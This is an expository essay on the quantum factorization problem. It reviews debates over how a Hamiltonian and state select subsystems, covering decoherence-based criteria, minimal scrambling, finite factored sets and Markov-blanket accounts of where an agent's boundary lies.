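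The last step uses a lemma that is wrong as Soulas and colleagues state it. They claim that an operator that takes product states to product states must act on each factor separately, but swapping two qubits also preserves product states. Their proof checks only what the operator does to basis states, and a controlled-not would pass that check even though it entangles other states. Westwick's theorem, which Stoica uses for the same purpose, allows the factors to be reordered and repairs the proof.

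A more serious weakness is that the list can be made to fit any TPS. Calculating the entropies of all the vectors in a chosen TPS produces a list that selects that TPS. For two qubits, the list has to contain all nine numbers that distinguish one TPS from another, so H and |ψ⟩ can be used to specify a TPS but give no reason to prefer it. Stoica compares this to fixing the electron's mass by hand and then announcing that it has emerged from the theory. Soulas and colleagues concede that their condition has less physical meaning than k-locality and offer it as a proof of principle. They also need to know the number and dimensions of the factors in advance, and they point out that most lists match no TPS.

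Stoica gives a simpler rule that also yields a single TPS. It sets the phases of the energy eigenstates so that all the components of |ψ⟩ are positive, which fixes a basis completely, and then labels the basis states in order of energy (00, 01, 10 and 11 for two qubits). Other orderings would work just as well, and they lead to as many TPSs as there are classical factorizations into bits, so the state reduces a continuum of alternatives to a finite set. But in every one of these TPSs, all the energy eigenstates are unentangled, which is seldom true of interacting parts.

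### Three ways to handle time

In a reply of March 2026, Stoica argues that Soulas and colleagues' TPS cannot account for the changes in entanglement seen in experiments. One of the polynomials is the constant 1, which gives back |ψ⟩ itself, so the list includes the entropies of the system's actual state. Suppose someone uses the list to find the TPS today and again tomorrow. If the TPS is the same at all times, time evolution preserves it, so the factors do not interact and their entanglement never changes. If the TPS is different tomorrow, tomorrow's state has the same entropies in tomorrow's TPS as today's state has in today's, so the entanglement has not changed in that case either.

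There are two ways to avoid unchanging entanglement. One can apply the list at a single moment and keep the resulting TPS, or revise the list continually to compensate exactly for the state's evolution, so that the TPS stays fixed. Stoica regards both as indirect ways of specifying the TPS by hand, and calls the choice between these two and unchanging entanglement a trilemma.

The same three options apply to the light switches. Suppose the criterion requires that a control the other bit and that the other bit currently be 0. In the state 10 this selects {a, b}, because b is 0 and c is 1. One step later the state is 11, and the criterion selects {a, c}. Someone who reapplied it at every step would report that the second bit is always 0, even though the right-hand switch keeps flipping. Applying the criterion only at the start selects {a, b} permanently, and b then alternates as it should.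 Requiring a 0 at even steps and a 1 at odd steps also selects {a, b} every time.

Stoica's general theorem, from the 2022 paper, covers any structure one might try to derive from H and |ψ⟩. Stoica calls a structure physically relevant if its relation to the state can differ between states that the Hamiltonian does not distinguish, as entanglement can differ from one time to another. The theorem states that a physically relevant structure is never unique, even up to unobservable differences. Soulas and colleagues disputed this and offered their TPS as a counterexample, but they did not examine whether it is physically relevant. They also objected that Stoica's method changes the state along with the TPS, and so proves nothing about a fixed state.

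Stoica has the stronger argument on this point. The 2022 proof takes the structure that belongs to the changed state, carries it back to the original state, and compares it with the structure already there. If the two structures relate differently to the original state, that state has two solutions. If they never differ in this way, the structure is not physically relevant. A TPS selected by a fixed list falls under the second case, so it is unique without contradicting the theorem. Soulas and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

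### Snapshots and histories

It does not follow that Hilbert space fundamentalism is false. Stoica (2026), in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, tries to refute it by arguing that it cannot account for change. The operator e^(−iHt) turns the state at time 0 into the state at time t and leaves H unchanged, so the triples for the two times are isomorphic. By the thesis, they therefore describe the same reality, but the world at time 0 differs from the world at time t.

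The weak premise is that a triple describes the world at one moment. In Carroll's statement of the view, the vector evolves in time. H and the state at any one moment determine the state at every other moment. A defender can therefore say that a triple describes a whole history, and that the triples for time 0 and time t describe the same history with different starting times, which doesn't change what happens in it.

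The alternatives that time evolution generates fit this reading. In the example of the switches, b and c go through the same sequence of values, one step apart. In the quantum case, a TPS moved forward by a time s gives the state at time t the same entanglement that the original TPS gives the state at time t − s. Two people who used these TPSs would agree on everything that happens except when it happens. A defender can therefore fix the TPS at one moment without claiming that the moment is special, because another moment would give the same history shifted in time.

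Stoica replies that if every moment is allowed, there are infinitely many TPSs at each time and no objective answer to how entangled two systems are now. That is correct, but it is not obvious that a complete description of the universe should include which moment is now. People learn the time from clocks, which are part of the history. Stoica also argues that if every description encoded in the state vector were equally real, the records in our brains would not be correlated with the objects they record. This is a reason not to admit all the unitaries that commute with H, but it doesn't apply to shifts in time, because they preserve every correlation between a record and its object.

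The defence works only if the state eliminates every alternative that is not a shift in time. For three qubits, the TPSs equivalent with respect to H form a family with at least four parameters, and time accounts for only one. Soulas and colleagues' list eliminates the others, but only because somebody put the answer into it. The arbitrariness of the list is therefore a bigger problem for the thesis than the passage of time. Defenders of the thesis lack a criterion that uses the state, has some independent physical motivation and leaves only the date open. Soulas and colleagues hope that their theorem will encourage a search for one.

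The dispute turns partly on which transformations merely redescribe the world. Stoica compares Hilbert space fundamentalism to affine geometry, which has straight lines and parallels but no distances or angles. Affine transformations can turn any triangle into any other, so a triangle printed on a page is equivalent in this geometry to one whose corners are three stars. Stoica argues that the full set of unitaries is similarly too large, and that only those that preserve the physical meaning of positions and other observables leave the world as it is. Soulas and colleagues hold that applying one unitary to all the structures in a theory changes none of its predictions. These claims are compatible if the TPS is one of the structures. Moving the state forward while keeping the TPS fixed is then a real change, but moving both together is not. Hilbert space fundamentalism is controversial because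 it starts without a TPS to keep fixed.

Stoica thinks a weaker version might be true, in which the Hamiltonian and the state determine the laws of a world but not what happens in it. The argument about time does not apply to this version because laws do not change. Stoica reads Cotler and colleagues' result this way, as a theorem about the form of the interactions. But even this version has limits in infinite dimensions, where, according to Stoica, all quantum worlds that contain an ideal clock have the same Hamiltonian up to a change of basis, however different their interactions are.

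### A boundary that an agent can change against

An agent has to be able to learn and to act. When a robot reads a thermometer, its memory becomes correlated with the temperature, and when it moves a box, the box's position comes to depend on what the robot computed. Both change the correlations between the robot and its surroundings. If the qubits in the example stand for a one-qubit memory and its surroundings, then in the TPS {a, c} the two are uncorrelated at t = 0 and maximally correlated at t = π/2. In {a, b} the parts don't interact, so the memory records nothing.

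This constrains any criterion for an agent's boundary that refers to the current state. Suppose we draw the boundary wherever the agent and its environment are least correlated, and redraw it at every moment. Harshman and Ranade's result implies that every pure state is a product in some TPS, so there is always a boundary with no correlation across it. An agent defined this way never learns anything, because whenever the robot reads the thermometer, the boundary is redrawn around other variables and the record no longer belongs to the robot.

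The boundary between agent and environment can change over time. An animal replaces much of its matter, and a company replaces its staff. Physicists can describe the same evolution in the Heisenberg picture, where the state is constant and the operators that define the subsystems change. Only the relative motion of state and boundary matters, and it disappears if the boundary is defined to follow the state exactly. A designer avoids this problem by identifying the robot's hardware once, when it is switched on, and tracking that hardware afterwards. This is the option of fixing a TPS at one moment, and it is harmless if the designer doesn't claim to have derived the robot from the Hamiltonian.

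Whether a theory of agents can treat equivalent TPSs as the same depends on what the theory is meant to explain. Equivalent TPSs have the same pattern of interactions, so a memory is connected to a sensor in the same way in each, and the laws permit the same kinds of agent. But what the memory contains at a given time can differ from one TPS to another. Determining whether a particular robot has seen the thermometer yet therefore requires choosing one TPS, and the Hamiltonian alone does not determine which.

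## Classical behaviour as the criterion

A factorization with local interactions may still have parts that behave nothing like objects. Carroll and Singh judge a factorization by how its parts behave, looking for a system that seldom becomes entangled with its environment and whose properties change predictably. Decoherence theory explains this behaviour for a known system and environment, and Carroll and Singh use the theory in reverse to identify the system and environment from the behaviour.

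### Pointer states

In any factorization into A and B, the Hamiltonian is a sum of a term for A alone, a term for B alone and an interaction. Suppose A and B are qubits that interact through λσᶻ⊗σᶻ, and B, the environment, starts in |+⟩. B rotates one way if A is in |0⟩ and the other way if A is in |1⟩, and the qubits stay unentangled in both cases. If A starts in |+⟩, B rotates both ways in superposition, and its state becomes a record of whether A is 0 or 1. After a time π/(4λ) this record is perfect, and no measurement on A alone can distinguish its state from an equal-probability random choice between |0⟩ and |1⟩. The pointer states of A are therefore |0⟩ and |1⟩, and σᶻ is its pointer observable.

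The linear entropy measures this loss. It equals 1 − Tr ρ², where ρ is the density matrix, a table of numbers that gives the probabilities for every measurement on A alone. It is 0 if A is unentangled and ½ if A is a maximally entangled qubit. In the example it is ½ sin²(2λt), which starts out as 2λ²t². For any interaction of the form λA⊗B and any unentangled starting state, Carroll and Singh find that the linear entropy begins as

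2λ²t² Var(A) Var(B),

where the variances measure how uncertain the observables A and B are. If A has an exact value, this expression is zero however strong the interaction is.

Zurek's rule is that the pointer observable commutes with the interaction when the interaction dominates the Hamiltonian. Forces usually depend on position, so position is often the pointer observable. *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (Adil, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) describes an oscillator whose pointer states depend on how strongly it is coupled to the environment. They have definite positions when the coupling is strong, are wave packets that swing back and forth when it is intermediate, and are energy eigenstates, which are spread out in space, when it is weak. Robustness against entanglement therefore does not guarantee that an object has a location.

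Carroll and Singh argue that most factorizations have no robust states. The interaction generally has (d_A² − 1)(d_B² − 1) terms, where d_A and d_B are the dimensions of the factors, and a product state has too few free parameters to prevent every term from creating entanglement. This count overstates the constraints for small systems, because the terms can cancel. If A is a single qubit, each state of A can be paired with at least one environment state so that no entanglement grows at order t². The state of A is still not a pointer state, because it would generally become entangled with a different environment state.

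### Why minimizing the interaction fails

If entanglement comes from interaction, the simplest idea is to look for the factorization with the weakest interaction. Tegmark (2015), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, tried this on what he calls the quantum factorization problem, which asks why observers perceive objects in ordinary space when one could equally well factorize a quantum field into waves that each fill all of space. He hoped to recover the familiar objects by dividing the world where the interaction is weakest, then dividing the pieces in the same way.

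He proved instead that the interaction is always smallest in a factorization where the energy eigenstates are product states. The size of the Hamiltonian, measured by the sum of the squares of its matrix entries, is the same in every factorization, so the interaction is smallest when the terms for the separate parts are largest. In any factorization, one can choose a basis inside each factor that makes those separate terms diagonal. Erasing the off-diagonal entries of the whole Hamiltonian then does not change them. The remaining diagonal entries are a weighted average of different orderings of the energies. The squared size of the separate terms is a convex function of these entries, so its value for the average cannot exceed its largest value among those orderings. Each ordering corresponds to a factorization where the energy eigenstates are product states, so one of these factorizations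 has the smallest interaction.

In such a factorization, the separate terms and the interaction all commute. A part in a superposition of its energy states can still change for a while, but if any interaction remains, a large environment soon destroys the superposition and leaves the part static. Tegmark concludes that in a world divided into maximally independent objects, "all change grinds to a halt". He calls this the quantum Zeno paradox, after the effect in which constant observation stops a system from changing. A baseball is different because its kinetic energy depends on momentum, which does not commute with the position-dependent forces on it.

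Adil and colleagues add that physicists often study decoherence in systems where the interaction is the largest term in the Hamiltonian. The interaction produces the pointer states in these systems, so a criterion that minimizes the interaction would count against such cases.

Tegmark therefore requires autonomy, which he defines as a combination of independence and substantial change. A classical object achieves both by staying within a narrow range of positions while that range moves. Tegmark measures how fast a state can change by the spread of its energy. The spread is largest for an equal superposition of the lowest and highest energies, but that state only oscillates like a single qubit. A state that uses all of a roughly evenly spaced spectrum can move in much more complicated ways, and its spread is smaller by a factor of only about √3. So a part of a system can have interesting dynamics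 near the maximum speed, but weak interaction alone does not produce such dynamics.

### Minimal scrambling

In the theorem, the factorization can vary without restriction. *Operational Quantum Mereology and Minimal Scrambling* compares only the divisions available to a particular observer. It gives the analogy of a solid dissolving in a beaker of liquid. Someone without special equipment would divide this system into beaker, liquid and solid, although the solid will dissolve and the beaker will eventually disintegrate. These parts mix with one another more slowly than the parts in alternative divisions do.

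Operators on different factors commute at first. Over time, an operator on one factor generally becomes an operator on both and stops commuting with operators on the other. The average squared size of the commutator, suitably normalized, grows as 2(t/τ)², and the preferred division is the one with the smallest scrambling rate, 1/τ. For two factors, this rate is the size of the interaction divided by the square root of the total dimension, so minimizing it over every factorization would lead back to Tegmark's static parts. Only restricting the search to a limited list of available divisions prevents this, and compiling that list requires knowing what the observer can do, as in Zanardi's earlier proposal.

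If the elementary qubits are known and only their grouping is in question, the calculation can be easy. For qubits that interact in pairs through products of Pauli operators with strengths Jᵢⱼ, the rate is the square root of the sum of Jᵢⱼ² over all pairs that the boundary separates. Minimizing it is the "minimum cut" problem of graph theory, which has fast algorithms. In one example, a four-by-four grid with random strengths, the best cut separates a single weakly connected qubit from the other fifteen. Finding a larger subsystem would require specifying its size. In a chain of N qubits with equal interactions between neighbours, all N − 1 places to cut the chain once are equally good.

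The preferred division can also change abruptly. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* illustrates this with qubits whose Hamiltonians have the form εσᶻ + Jσˣ. The available structures here are bases instead of factors, and the least scrambling basis is tilted by an angle arctan(J/ε). The small change from ε = 0.01 and J = 0 to ε = 0 and J = 0.01 increases this angle from zero to 90 degrees. In a second model, which has two groups of qubits joined in pairs, the same formula determines the best division into two subsystems. The minimum scrambling rate stays at zero throughout both models, even where the structure that achieves it changes abruptly.

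*Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* defines a transition as a point where this sensitivity becomes infinite in the limit of a large system. In the solvable models this happens, for instance, if J shrinks as 1/N and ε as 1/N². A more natural example is an Ising chain with a transverse field of 1.05 and a variable field h along the direction of the interaction. Minimizing the long-time scrambling numerically gave a sharp peak in sensitivity at h = 0, where the chain is equivalent to a set of free fermions. A finite chain can only provide evidence of a transition, and the definition assumes a single best division, which fails when several tie. Still, an agent's boundary defined by minimal scrambling could move far after a tiny change in the machine's couplings, even if the machine kept working as before.

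### Carroll and Singh's algorithm

Carroll and Singh allow strong interactions and test two things, whether the system resists entanglement and whether its pointer observable stays predictable. For a given Hamiltonian and given dimensions d_A and d_B, their procedure is:

1. Find a candidate pointer observable. Among products O_A⊗O_B of fixed size, with the identity excluded, choose the one that comes closest to commuting with the interaction.
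2. Prepare d_A test states, one peaked around each eigenstate of O_A. In each of them, put the environment in an equal superposition of the eigenstates of O_B.
3. For each test state, calculate the second time derivatives of the linear entropy and the pointer entropy at t = 0. The pointer entropy is 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th value of O_A.
4. Take the larger of the two derivatives, and average the results over the test states.
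5. Repeat this for other factorizations and choose the one with the lowest average.

The linear entropy starts at zero and cannot be negative, so its initial first derivative is zero and entanglement first appears in the second derivative. Taking the larger number means that low entanglement cannot offset poor predictability, or the reverse. Carroll and Singh call the combined quantity the Schwinger entropy.

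The third step detects candidates from the first step that are poor pointer observables. For example, the product σᶻ⊗σᶻ commutes exactly with the interaction σˣ⊗σˣ + σʸ⊗σʸ + σᶻ⊗σᶻ, yet this interaction entangles |0⟩ with |+⟩.

Predictability depends mainly on the system's own term in the Hamiltonian. Carroll and Singh study this with a finite-dimensional version of position and momentum, in which positions are arranged in a ring. They call an operator collimated if it moves a state mostly to nearby positions. Among whole-number powers of momentum, the square is the most collimated, while a random operator spreads a state almost evenly over the ring. In numerical tests with a 27-dimensional system, uncertainty in position grew more slowly when the Hamiltonian was more collimated. The kinetic energy of ordinary objects is proportional to the square of momentum, which helps explain why they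 keep fairly definite positions.

Carroll and Singh's worked example has two identical oscillators, with an interaction that is proportional to the product of their positions and strong enough to dominate. They started from the factorization into the two oscillators, applied a series of small random transformations, and scored each new factorization by its Schwinger entropy after a short time. The original factorization had the lowest score. When they took larger steps, the score rose quickly and levelled off at a value typical of random factorizations.

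This shows that the familiar oscillators score better than the alternatives the search visited, but the search started from those oscillators. Carroll and Singh also left out factorizations that decouple the oscillators, because the interaction no longer dominates in them. The normal modes give one such factorization. They never become entangled if they start unentangled, so they could have scored better than the familiar oscillators in an unrestricted search.

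The method has other limits. Its user must fix the sizes of the factors in advance. The derivatives describe only the start of the evolution. Carroll and Singh argue that a factorization that fails at short times will not recover later, but one that passes may still fail later. The test states are unentangled, which they justify by the low entropy of the early universe. The search may also be impractical because there are so many factorizations to try. Finally, the procedure builds its own test states instead of using the actual state of the world, so it gives the same score to any two TPSs related by a symmetry of the Hamiltonian.

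A more basic difficulty is that a static factorization can get a perfect score. The two qubits with energy 2a + b are again an example. In the factorization {b, c}, the energy is 3b + 2c − 4bc. Apart from a constant, this equals −½σᶻ for b plus −σᶻ⊗σᶻ for the interaction, so the interaction dominates. The product σᶻ⊗σᶻ commutes with the interaction and can serve as the candidate pointer observable. If b starts as 0 or 1, it keeps that value forever and never becomes entangled with c, whatever state c is in. Both derivatives are zero. With the same kind of pointer observable, {a, b} and {a, c} also score zero, so all three factorizations tie for first place. Requiring a dominant interaction would remove two of them but leave {b, c}, in which the pointer value never changes.

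The pointer entropy causes this because motion does not improve the score. If a system starts at an exact position, moving to the next position and spreading over several positions both make the original position less probable. A wider packet can move without increasing the pointer entropy, but it still scores no better than a packet at rest. Carroll and Singh separately ask that position and momentum approximately obey the classical equations of motion. This condition is closer to what people mean by classical behaviour, but the score does not include it.

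### Several classical divisions of one Hamiltonian

Adil and colleagues searched for factorizations over much longer times. Their program starts with a random factorization and adjusts it to reduce the system's linear entropy, averaged over many moments in a period up to about a hundred times as long as decoherence usually takes. Most of their published results are for one system qubit and two environment qubits (eight dimensions in total). They got similar results in larger cases, up to two system qubits and four environment qubits (64 dimensions).

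They tested four kinds of Hamiltonian. Two were versions of the central spin model, one in which a single qubit interacts with each of the others and one with those interactions switched off. The third was a product of random operators on the system and environment, and the fourth was completely random. They tried three treatments of the initial state for each kind and ran the program about a hundred times per combination. With the initial state fixed, the program succeeded only for the version without interactions. When it could adjust the system's initial state, it also succeeded for the product Hamiltonian. When it could adjust the initial state of the whole, it found lasting solutions for all four kinds.

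| Kind of solution | What stays unentangled |
|---|---|
| Decoupled | Every product state, because the parts do not interact |
| Block-diagonal | A complete set of system states that never change |
| Approximate eigenstate | One state that does change, for far longer than decoherence usually takes |
| Furnace | Some system states, but only with certain environment states |
| Extended coherence | Some states, for 10 to 100 times the usual decoherence time |

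The name "furnace" comes from a comparison with a pendulum in a laboratory. The pendulum behaves classically at room temperature, but if the room gets hot enough, it burns and its atoms disperse. The Hamiltonian is the same, and only the environment's state has changed. Adil and colleagues are cautious about the extended-coherence solutions because some may result from incomplete optimization.

Block-diagonal solutions exist for every Hamiltonian whose state space can be divided into factors of the chosen sizes. Labelling each energy eigenstate with a pair of numbers (i, j), where i describes the system and j the environment, gives one such solution. The Hamiltonian cannot change i, so a system with a definite i stays unentangled with the environment, whatever state the environment starts in. A system in a superposition of different values of i generally decoheres. The states of definite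 i are therefore pointer states, but they do not change over time. This is consistent with Carroll and Singh's conclusion that generic Hamiltonians have no quasi-classical factorization, because they were looking for ordinary classical dynamics.

One Hamiltonian can therefore have several quasi-classical factorizations. In the search, the interacting central spin model had a decoupled solution, a block-diagonal one and a mixture of the two. The construction used by Adil and colleagues shows that a single random Hamiltonian can also have several. Their random runs could not show this, because each used a new Hamiltonian. In the construction, eight energy eigenstates can fill a two-by-four table in 8! ways. The order of the rows and columns doesn't matter, so dividing by 2! and 4! leaves 840. If the energies are all different, the Hamiltonian takes a different form in each of these 840 factorizations,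 and every one has a complete set of pointer states.

Adil and colleagues call such alternatives "realms" and know of no physical measure for choosing among them. They doubt that dividing the world into more than two parts would help, since that adds more possibilities. But a choice is needed only if one of the realms is supposed to be the real one. For an engineer with the qubits in a laboratory, each realm describes degrees of freedom that somebody with the right probe could use, and those that resist entanglement may be good places to store quantum information.

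### A factorization in which nothing happens

Schwindt (2012), in *Nothing happens in the Universe of the Everett Interpretation*, argues that if only the state vector and the Hamiltonian are fundamental, we should prefer a factorization in which nothing happens. His example is a device with three pointer positions, 0, + and −, that measures a two-state object. Together they have six dimensions. The measurement turns

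(|0↑⟩ + |0↓⟩)/√2 into (|+↑⟩ + |−↓⟩)/√2,

which entangles the device with the object. Now define two new basis vectors, |e₁⟩ and |e₂⟩, as the sum and difference of these two states, divided by √2. The initial state is (|e₁⟩ + |e₂⟩)/√2 and the final state is (|e₁⟩ − |e₂⟩)/√2, so the measurement only reverses a sign. In a new factorization, |e₁⟩ and |e₂⟩ can be two states of a new object, paired with the same state of a new device. The new device then does nothing, and no entanglement appears.

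An outside observer can have a reason to prefer the original factorization, because they can read the original device and not the new one. But one can include that observer in the system and repeat the construction until no observer remains outside. Schwindt compares the result to empty, flat spacetime, which looks like an expanding universe in some coordinates. That spacetime isn't really expanding, and Schwindt thinks the apparent events in the quantum state don't really happen either.

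For the Hamiltonian as a whole, Schwindt proposes either a factorization whose parts do not interact or, if none exists, one that labels the energy eigenstates arbitrarily. He claims that only phases change in the second case. But {a, c} is such a factorization, and changes of phase alone entangled its two qubits. He also proposes a factorization that moves with the state, so that the state is always the same product. This does remove every event, for the same reason that redrawing the boundary at every moment prevents an agent from learning.

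The existence of a quiet factorization does not show that nothing happens in the others. To conclude that, Schwindt needs the further premise that the simplest factorization describes what really occurs. Defenders of the many-worlds interpretation can reject this premise, but they then have to explain, without appealing to simplicity, why a more eventful factorization deserves attention.

### Why an agent should be classical

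One possible reason to use classical behaviour as the criterion is that agents need records. Tegmark compares memory to a solid. A name engraved on a gold ring is still there years later, while one traced on the surface of a pond disappears within a second. A useful memory must also be easy to write to, and a computer needs complex dynamics too. Pointer states provide the durability, because if a robot's memory holds 0 or 1 and these are pointer states, passing air molecules may carry away copies of the value without disturbing it. These copies also let several observers learn the value and agree about it.

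The same reasoning excludes frozen factorizations. In {b, c}, the bit b is a perfectly stable memory, but no reading can be written to it. An agent's memory has to take on a new value when a signal arrives and then keep it. This requires pointer states that persist between interactions and dynamics that can move the system from one to another. The requirement is close to Tegmark's autonomy and stricter than either entropy in Carroll and Singh's score.

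An agent can keep records without every part of it being classical. A robot could use a quantum computer to plan its movements, with qubits that stay in superposition until the calculation ends. Its stored readings and motor commands would have pointer states, but the qubits would be useful during the calculation only as long as the environment did not monitor them. A boundary drawn around only the robot's classical variables would leave out these qubits, which help determine its choices.

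The criterion is circular if it is meant to explain why people see a world of classical objects, because it selects the factorization that contains such objects. Adil and colleagues object similarly to requiring locality, which they regard as imposing a "classical prejudice" on Hilbert space. The physicist David Deutsch once proposed to identify the right factorization from the fact that a measurement had taken place, but Schwindt replies that whether one has taken place already depends on the factorization. Carroll and Singh's proposal avoids the charge of circularity if it is meant only to find the most useful description, but then someone with purposes has to judge what is useful.

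A non-circular explanation would derive classicality from an independent account of observers. Tegmark attempts this by proposing that a conscious system must store and process information, be fairly independent of its surroundings, and not consist of nearly independent parts. These principles are conjectures about consciousness, and an agent may not need to be conscious. The principles also do not yet yield the familiar objects. Tegmark measured how unified the information in a quantum state is, allowing every factorization, and found no state in numerical searches with more than about a quarter of a bit. He took this as a sign that the account needs further principles.

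The criterion is easier to defend as a test of a boundary someone has already proposed. An engineer can check whether the charge on a memory cell survives contact with its surroundings, changes when the program writes to it, and otherwise stays the same. Failing the test would be good evidence that the cell cannot serve as the robot's memory. Passing would be weaker evidence that it can, because a stone's position also survives contact with the air and changes predictably when someone kicks it.

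## From elementary parts to a bounded agent

Suppose some criterion did single out one factorization, and it consists of 100 sites. We still have to decide which sites belong to the agent. Each site can go to the agent or to the environment, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 2 divisions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, that leave neither side empty. Even if we know that the agent has ten sites, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose them. If the sites lie in a row and the agent has to be one unbroken block of any size, the number falls to 5,049. But that rule would exclude a company with offices in two cities, or a robot whose computer controls it by radio.

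### Boundaries and frames

Garrabrant distinguishes boundaries from frames. Suppose we have a list of objects, such as atoms or cells, each with its own set of possible states. A boundary sorts the objects into those inside the agent and those outside. A frame writes the state space as a product A × E, where A contains the agent's possible states and E the environment's. Every boundary gives a frame, because the states of the objects inside make up A and those of the objects outside make up E.

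Most frames do not come from a boundary. A boundary can divide three light switches into agent and environment in six ways. But the switches have eight joint states, and there are 840 ways to write these as a product of a two-state factor and a four-state one, the same number as for Adil and colleagues' eight energy eigenstates. Either factor can be the agent, so there are 1,680 frames.

An encrypted program is a practical case. Suppose it stores a random key on one server and the bitwise XOR of its memory and the key on another. Each memory bit is then 0 if the corresponding bits on the two servers agree and 1 if they differ. A boundary around one server contains no information about the memory, because each server's contents look random by themselves. A boundary around both servers also includes the key, which is unrelated to what the program remembers. The frame whose factors are the memory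 and the key separates the two.

Garrabrant expects frames to matter most for things like genes, memes and algorithms, which do not come with a list of objects. He adds that a list of objects is itself a way of factoring the state space, so anyone who starts from one has already done some of the factoring. He had hoped to use finite factored sets to find a single true factorization underlying all the others, but later concluded that we may need several frames with no common refinement.

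An agent and its environment may also overlap. Suppose three switches stand in a row, with the left and middle switches forming the agent and the middle and right ones forming the environment. Each side has four states, but together they have eight instead of sixteen, because they share the middle switch. Once its position is fixed, every combination of the other two is possible. This condition concerns only which combinations are possible, and a Markov blanket is the version of the same idea for probabilities. Garrabrant treats the overlap as a thick boundary. It resembles the variable that two quantum subsystems share when their algebras have a nontrivial centre.

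### How a Markov blanket separates inside from outside

Let x stand for the variables inside, y for those outside and b for a third set. Then b is a Markov blanket if

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

Once we know b, learning y tells us nothing more about x. Judea Pearl introduced the term for graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. A small example is a program that turns on a lamp after dark:

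darkness → sensor → program → lamp → passer-by

manual switch → lamp

Suppose it is dark half the time, the sensor is right 90% of the time, and the program's memory copies the sensor correctly 90% of the time. If it is dark, the memory holds "dark" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if we know the sensor reads "dark", the probability is 0.9 whether or not it really is dark, so the sensor separates the program from the sky.

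On the other side, the blanket must include the manual switch as well as the lamp. The lamp is on if the program or a person using the manual switch turns it on, and each does so independently half the time. If the lamp is on, the probability that the program turned it on is ⅔. If we then learn that nobody used the manual switch, this probability rises to 1. In any graph without cycles, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. For the program, these are the sensor, the lamp and the manual switch.

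Variables like the manual switch are a problem for treating blankets as the boundaries of agents. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues give the example of the knee-jerk reflex in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both make neurons in the spine fire. The hammer is therefore in the blanket of the brain's command, although nobody would call it part of the patient's boundary. If we add the stretched tendon to the model between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket. The graph also does not identify the agent, because every variable has a blanket and we have to choose what goes inside before we can find it.

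### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a general theory of living and thinking systems on Markov blankets. His free energy principle holds that anything with a blanket can be described as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. The theory divides the blanket into sensory variables s and active variables a. Changes in the external variables y and in s may depend on anything except the internal variables x, and changes in x and a may depend on anything except y. According to the theory, the internal variables encode a probability distribution q(y) over the external ones, and tend to change so as to reduce the free energy

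F = −log p(s, a) + KL(q(y) ‖ p(y | s, a)).

The first term measures how improbable the blanket's state is. The second, which is never negative, measures how far q is from the correct probabilities given that state. Reducing F by improving q is a standard way to do approximate Bayesian inference. If the principle held for everything with a blanket, physics would determine an agent's beliefs as well as its boundary.

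Friston illustrated the idea in 2013 with a simulation of particles in a fluid. He drew a graph of which particles affected which electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and labelled their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. The blanket particles formed a ring around the inside, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston leaves the mechanical forces between the particles out of the graph without giving a reason, and that a ring is unsurprising when the forces have a short range. They call a blanket in a statistical model a "Pearl blanket" and a supposed boundary in the world a "Friston blanket", and argue that inferring the second from the first requires further assumptions.

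A defender of Markov blankets can reply that the choice of model need not be arbitrary, since some models predict the data better or more simply than others. A theory of agents also need not give a single boundary, because a cell and the animal that contains it may each have their own. But a defender who replies this way concedes that blankets alone cannot identify the agents.

### Influence and correlation

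Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that the literature on the principle defines a blanket in two ways. Under one definition, the inside and the outside do not act on each other directly, and under the other, they are statistically independent in the long run, given the blanket's present state. Biehl and colleagues prove with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other.

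A wall between two rooms satisfies the condition about influence but not the one about statistics. Suppose the wall's temperature b fluctuates at random around its average, and the air temperatures x and y on either side follow it:

db/dt = −b + noise, dx/dt = −x + cb + noise, dy/dt = −y + cb + noise,

where the noise terms are independent and equally strong. Neither room affects the other. But the long-run correlation between x and y, given b, is c²/(4 + c²), which is 0.2 when c = 1. Both rooms are still responding to the wall's earlier temperatures, and its present temperature does not reveal what those were.

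Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems of this kind with weak interactions. The blanket exists if one ignores effects proportional to the square of the interaction strength. Including those effects usually removes it, as in the example, where the correlation is proportional to c² for small c. Exceptions include systems whose coefficients happen to cancel and systems whose blankets have two layers. The derivation of the free energy principle also requires that certain circulating flows do not cross between the four sets of variables. Aguilera and colleagues find that this holds only if the influences between the sets are symmetric, which one would not expect of an animal and its surroundings.

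Even where these conditions hold, the step to inference is doubtful. Aguilera and colleagues argue that it wrongly equates the rate of change of an average with the average rate of change. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample to the central lemma in Friston's original argument. They also show that under one later set of assumptions, the four sets form a chain in which the sensory variables affect the internal ones only through the active ones, which makes "sensory" a questionable name. They do not conclude that the general idea is worthless.

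Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply by working out exactly when a lack of direct influence gives statistical independence. For linear systems, the product of two matrices has to be zero, one describing the circulating flows and the other the conditional correlations. They argue that if interactions are local, both matrices consist mostly of zeros in a large system, so the product will almost always be zero. If nonzero entries were in random places, two lists of 1,000 numbers with five nonzero entries each would have a 97.5% chance of not overlapping. In a local system, however, the nonzero entries that matter are likely to cluster at the boundary, where the inside and outside come close together. Adding more rooms to the building would not remove the correlation between the two rooms on either side of the wall. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that somebody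 still has to check whether realistic models meet their conditions.

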